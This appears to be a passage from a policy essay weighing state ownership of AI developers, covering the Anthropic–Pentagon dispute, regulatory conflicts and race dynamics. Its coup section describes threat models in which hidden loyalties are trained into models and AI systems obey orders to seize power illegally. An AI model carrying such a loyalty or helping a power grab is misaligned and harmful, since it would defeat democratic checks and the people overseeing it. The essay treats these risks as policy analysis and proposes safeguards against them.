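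Other supporters base their case on how AI was made. Developers trained their models on books, articles and computer code written by millions of people, most of whom the developers did not pay. Dustin Guastella therefore argues in Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the public built AI and should own it. This is a better argument for sharing the money than for taking control. A tax or licence fee could repay the public for its writing without giving the state a say over when a company releases a model. The argument that AI is dangerous, however, justifies control even if AI never makes a profit.

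Neither argument supports national ownership very well. The people at risk, and the people whose writing trained the models, live all over the world, and an American state project would leave most of them out. Even Americans might have little say. Bostrom points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and they learned very little. Vice President Harry Truman did not know of it until after President Roosevelt died.

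A public shareholder can also fail to notice what its company is doing. Wilkins and Tucker mention Volkswagen as a company with a public owner. The German state of Lower Saxony had a fifth of the votes and two seats on its supervisory board the whole time Volkswagen was cheating on diesel emissions tests.

Some socialists doubt that nationalising AI would change much. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) calls AI a weapon against workers, designed to cheapen labour and concentrate power, and argues that it would keep that purpose under state ownership. The incentive to cut safety corners would similarly remain if the state kept the companies' goals and deadlines.

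### How a state owner could abuse its power

A leader who wants to seize power illegally needs soldiers and officials to cooperate. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to parliament, many soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. Lawmakers got into the building and voted against martial law within three hours.

AI could remove this protection, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey every order. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into a model before the army or the civil service adopted it. A small group could keep the most capable model to itself and use it to plan a coup, break into computer systems or design weapons.

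A company's chief executive could attempt some of this too, so private ownership does not rule out a coup. But they would first have to get AI into the armed forces or defeat them. A president who controlled a state developer would already command the armed forces and could order them to adopt its systems.

The danger is greater if the state has the only project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers merging the West's developers, not necessarily by nationalising them, and expects a merged project to work very closely with the American government. A company with competitors has to sell its best models or lose customers, so outsiders soon have something nearly as good. A single project could keep its best model secret. Fewer independent experts would have the skill to find a hidden loyalty, and nobody else would have a comparable AI to resist with.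 However, having more projects gives more people the opportunity to try.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute worries more about censorship. He points out that the Trump administration used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A government with similar power over an AI company could press it to change how a model answers questions about an election. Millions of users might get slightly different answers without noticing, which would make the interference harder to detect than the closure of a newspaper.

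Governments can apply pressure without owning anything. Thierer's own example is Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licences because of their coverage of the Iran war. But Carr made his threats in public, where broadcasters could object and go to court, whereas an owner can give the manager instructions in private.

Thierer also expects favouritism. If officials decide which companies get contracts and protection, companies will put more effort into pleasing politicians. He quotes an OECD warning that state-owned companies can become "conduits for political finance, patronage, and personal or related-party enrichment". His other main complaint, that state ownership would hold back innovation, matters less to people who want to slow the race. He would accept broad taxes and general regulations, so he does not object in principle to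 making AI companies pay more.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, according to Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. Anthropic's terms forbade using its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree.

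Anthropic refused on 26 February. Five days later Hegseth declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk". The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without human control. He also thought the law had not caught up with what AI could do with personal data that governments can collect or buy. A promise to use AI lawfully may protect people less than it seems to, because the government's own lawyers are usually the first to decide what is lawful. From 2006, the National Security Agency relied on government lawyers' advice to secretly collect records of most Americans' phone calls. The public found out in 2013, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the programme.

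The Pentagon's case also has a democratic basis, because the president and Congress, who decide how the armed forces may fight, are elected and Amodei is not. The Pentagon also worried that a supplier able to restrict or alter its model might do so during an operation. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, summarises the department's position as a refusal to rely on a supplier whose limits could interfere with essential military operations. That position explains why the Pentagon might choose another supplier, but it less clearly justifies an official label that also restricts what other contractors may use.

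The courts have disagreed. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk under a 2018 law on government purchasing.

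Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued that the ruling gave the head of the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even those that had shown no hostility, and that Hegseth had denied Anthropic the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that a rehearing was likely, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

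If the government had owned Anthropic, there would probably have been no dispute. The director of a state laboratory who refused an order could resign or be dismissed, but could not normally sue. As a private company, Anthropic could refuse, explain itself in public and ask a court to decide.

That protection was limited because the Pentagon had three other suppliers and Anthropic's managers could change their minds at any time. A government that prefers the developer with the fewest restrictions also gives every developer a reason to drop its own, and no tax on profit would slow that race to cut corners. Kevin Roose, a technology journalist, said in March that the country might be living through "an early dress rehearsal" for nationalisation, according to Futurism.

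### Owner, customer and regulator at once

The American government already buys AI and has some power to regulate it. If it also owned the developers, a safety official who delayed a model could cost the Treasury money and deny the armed forces something they wanted. The Atomic Energy Commission had a milder version of this conflict.

Owning shares in only some developers would create a different problem. Suppose the government owns a tenth of one developer and none of its rival. A safety rule that moved $100 billion of market value from the rival to that developer would raise the value of the government's stake by $10 billion, whether or not the rule made anyone safer. The rival would then have a reason to offer the government shares too.

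Similarly, the Federal Housing Finance Agency has both regulated and controlled Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge mortgage companies, since the government rescued them in 2008. In 2025 the agency's director, Bill Pulte, made himself chairman of both companies while still supervising them as their regulator.

A regulator can become too close to companies it doesn't own. Thierer quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to equate the public interest with the interests of the existing companies, because it relies on them. Kahn later ran the agency that controlled American airline routes and fares, and concluded that it should close. A government that depended on one AI developer for its defence would be under more pressure to side with that company than an airline regulator would. The AI Now Institute describes how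 talk of an arms race already makes any restraint on AI companies look unpatriotic, like blocking the Manhattan Project.

Companies may see this closeness as an advantage. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a state stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and there is a 20% chance that Congress will pass a safety law that halves its value. The shareholders' stake is then worth $900 billion on average. If giving the government 5% of the shares reduces that chance to 10%, the company will be worth $950 billion on average, and the shareholders' remaining 95% will be worth $902.5 billion, slightly more than if they had kept all the shares.

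In that example, the public would gain a stake worth $47.5 billion, but its chance of getting the safety law would halve. It is only a suspicion that the companies intend this, and OpenAI has given a more generous reason for its offer. But the incentive exists whatever their motives, and it is strongest for a small stake, which costs shareholders little.

### Safeguards and how they could fail

An independent commission could hold the shares, as in the Sanders bill, and the president could dismiss its members only for serious failings. That protection may not last. Congress gave the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency similar protection, but the Supreme Court struck it down in 2021. That case concerned an agency with a single head, but in 2025 President Trump also dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission without giving any of the reasons the law allows.

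Dividing the votes among many shareholders would make it harder for any one of them to take over, but the shares with extra votes that Bostrom suggests could concentrate power. In his example, each share in the top class carries 1,000 votes, compared with one for an ordinary share. Ordinary votes also tend to become concentrated. Three investment firms, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in America's largest listed companies.

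A legislature can question the managers of a state-owned AI developer and refuse them money. Schneier and Sanders rely on Congress to make publicly owned AI models open and responsive to the public. But a developer that sold its own services might not need money from Congress, and legislators can't do much about secrets they aren't allowed to discuss. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee, warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government was interpreting its surveillance powers, but he could not tell them what that interpretation was.

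Publishing how each commissioner or director voted would help voters see who had approved a dangerous release. The US Federal Reserve names the members who vote against its interest-rate decisions, publishes minutes three weeks later and releases full transcripts after about five years. An AI commission could do the same, but it would need to release transcripts much sooner because the technology changes so fast. It would have to leave out details that could help a foreign rival, and officials could use that exception to hide abuses. Published votes would also make it easier to punish a commissioner who had delayed a popular product.

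The AI could be a safeguard if developers trained it to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. Davidson and colleagues recommend this, along with outside checks for hidden loyalties. The AI's refusal would partly replace the check provided by soldiers who refuse to fire. But whoever controls the training can remove the refusal, and a government that considers a supplier's limits a security risk may be reluctant to accept limits built into the model.

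Several of these protections together would be safer than one, provided they were independent. Suppose three bodies must all approve any military use of a superintelligence, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly approving an abuse. If they decide independently, the chance that all three approve it is less than 1%. If the same president chose the members of all three, that chance could be close to 20%.

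### Dividing control can restart the race

The surest way to stop one project from dominating is to have another of similar strength. A government could run two laboratories under separate boards, so that each could examine the other's models and report misconduct. But a laboratory eager to expose its rival probably also hates losing to it, and in the race model this aversion to losing makes the leader cut precautions.

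The table gives the results when one project is 0.2 ahead of the other and there is no foreign competitor. The enmity values are only illustrative.

| Arrangement | Who could resist an abuse of power | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|
| One state project | Staff, courts and any legislators who know about it | 1 |
| One state project that needs several bodies' approval | Those bodies as well | 1 |
| Two state projects with guaranteed budgets (enmity 0.4) | The other project | 0.50 |
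| Two state projects competing for budgets (enmity 0.8) | The other project, which has a strong motive | 0.25 |

In the model, two public projects that compete for money and prestige are no safer than two private companies. Guaranteed budgets would help, but the leader could choose complete safety only if enmity fell to 0.2. At that level, the second laboratory would care little about losing and might not look hard for its rival's mistakes.

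The table also suggests that dividing the power to approve AI, instead of the power to build it, could reduce the conflict. A single project that needed several bodies' consent would have no domestic rival, and each extra veto would slow it down. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, so that they compete for customers without each training a more powerful system. The main weakness of all such rules, which Forethought also identifies, is that they depend on policy. A government can reverse policy more easily than it can abolish rival companies by decree, and Forethought asks what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring the rules.

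Bostrom prefers to keep a private company alongside the government, so that neither can act without the other. Anthropic's refusal is an example of what that might look like, and the Pentagon's response shows how hard a government may push back. But a company will resist the state only if its owners and managers keep some independence, and they usually keep part of the prize too. In the race model, the leader's safety was 0.6 when the state owned half of each developer and could consider them together, compared with 1 under full state ownership, so keeping somebody outside the government who can refuse meant accepting less safety.

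Whether merging all the developers under the state would do more good than harm depends on the risks of a disaster and of a permanent dictatorship, neither of which anyone can measure well. Suppose the merger would cut the risk of a disaster from 20% to 10%. If it also raised the risk of a permanent dictatorship from 1% to 12%, the chance of avoiding both would stay at about 79%. With any larger increase, the merger would do more harm than good.

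Forethought tentatively thinks that merging the West's AI projects would probably be harmful, mainly because it would concentrate power, but it warns against confidence either way. In 2024 it thought that regulation could control much of the racing between Western companies, and that the companies might also compete to look safe. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause makes such competition look less likely, and Congress has yet to pass any of the main bills that would test whether regulation can control the racing. The Pentagon dispute gives more reason to worry about what a government would do with an AI developer that could not refuse it.
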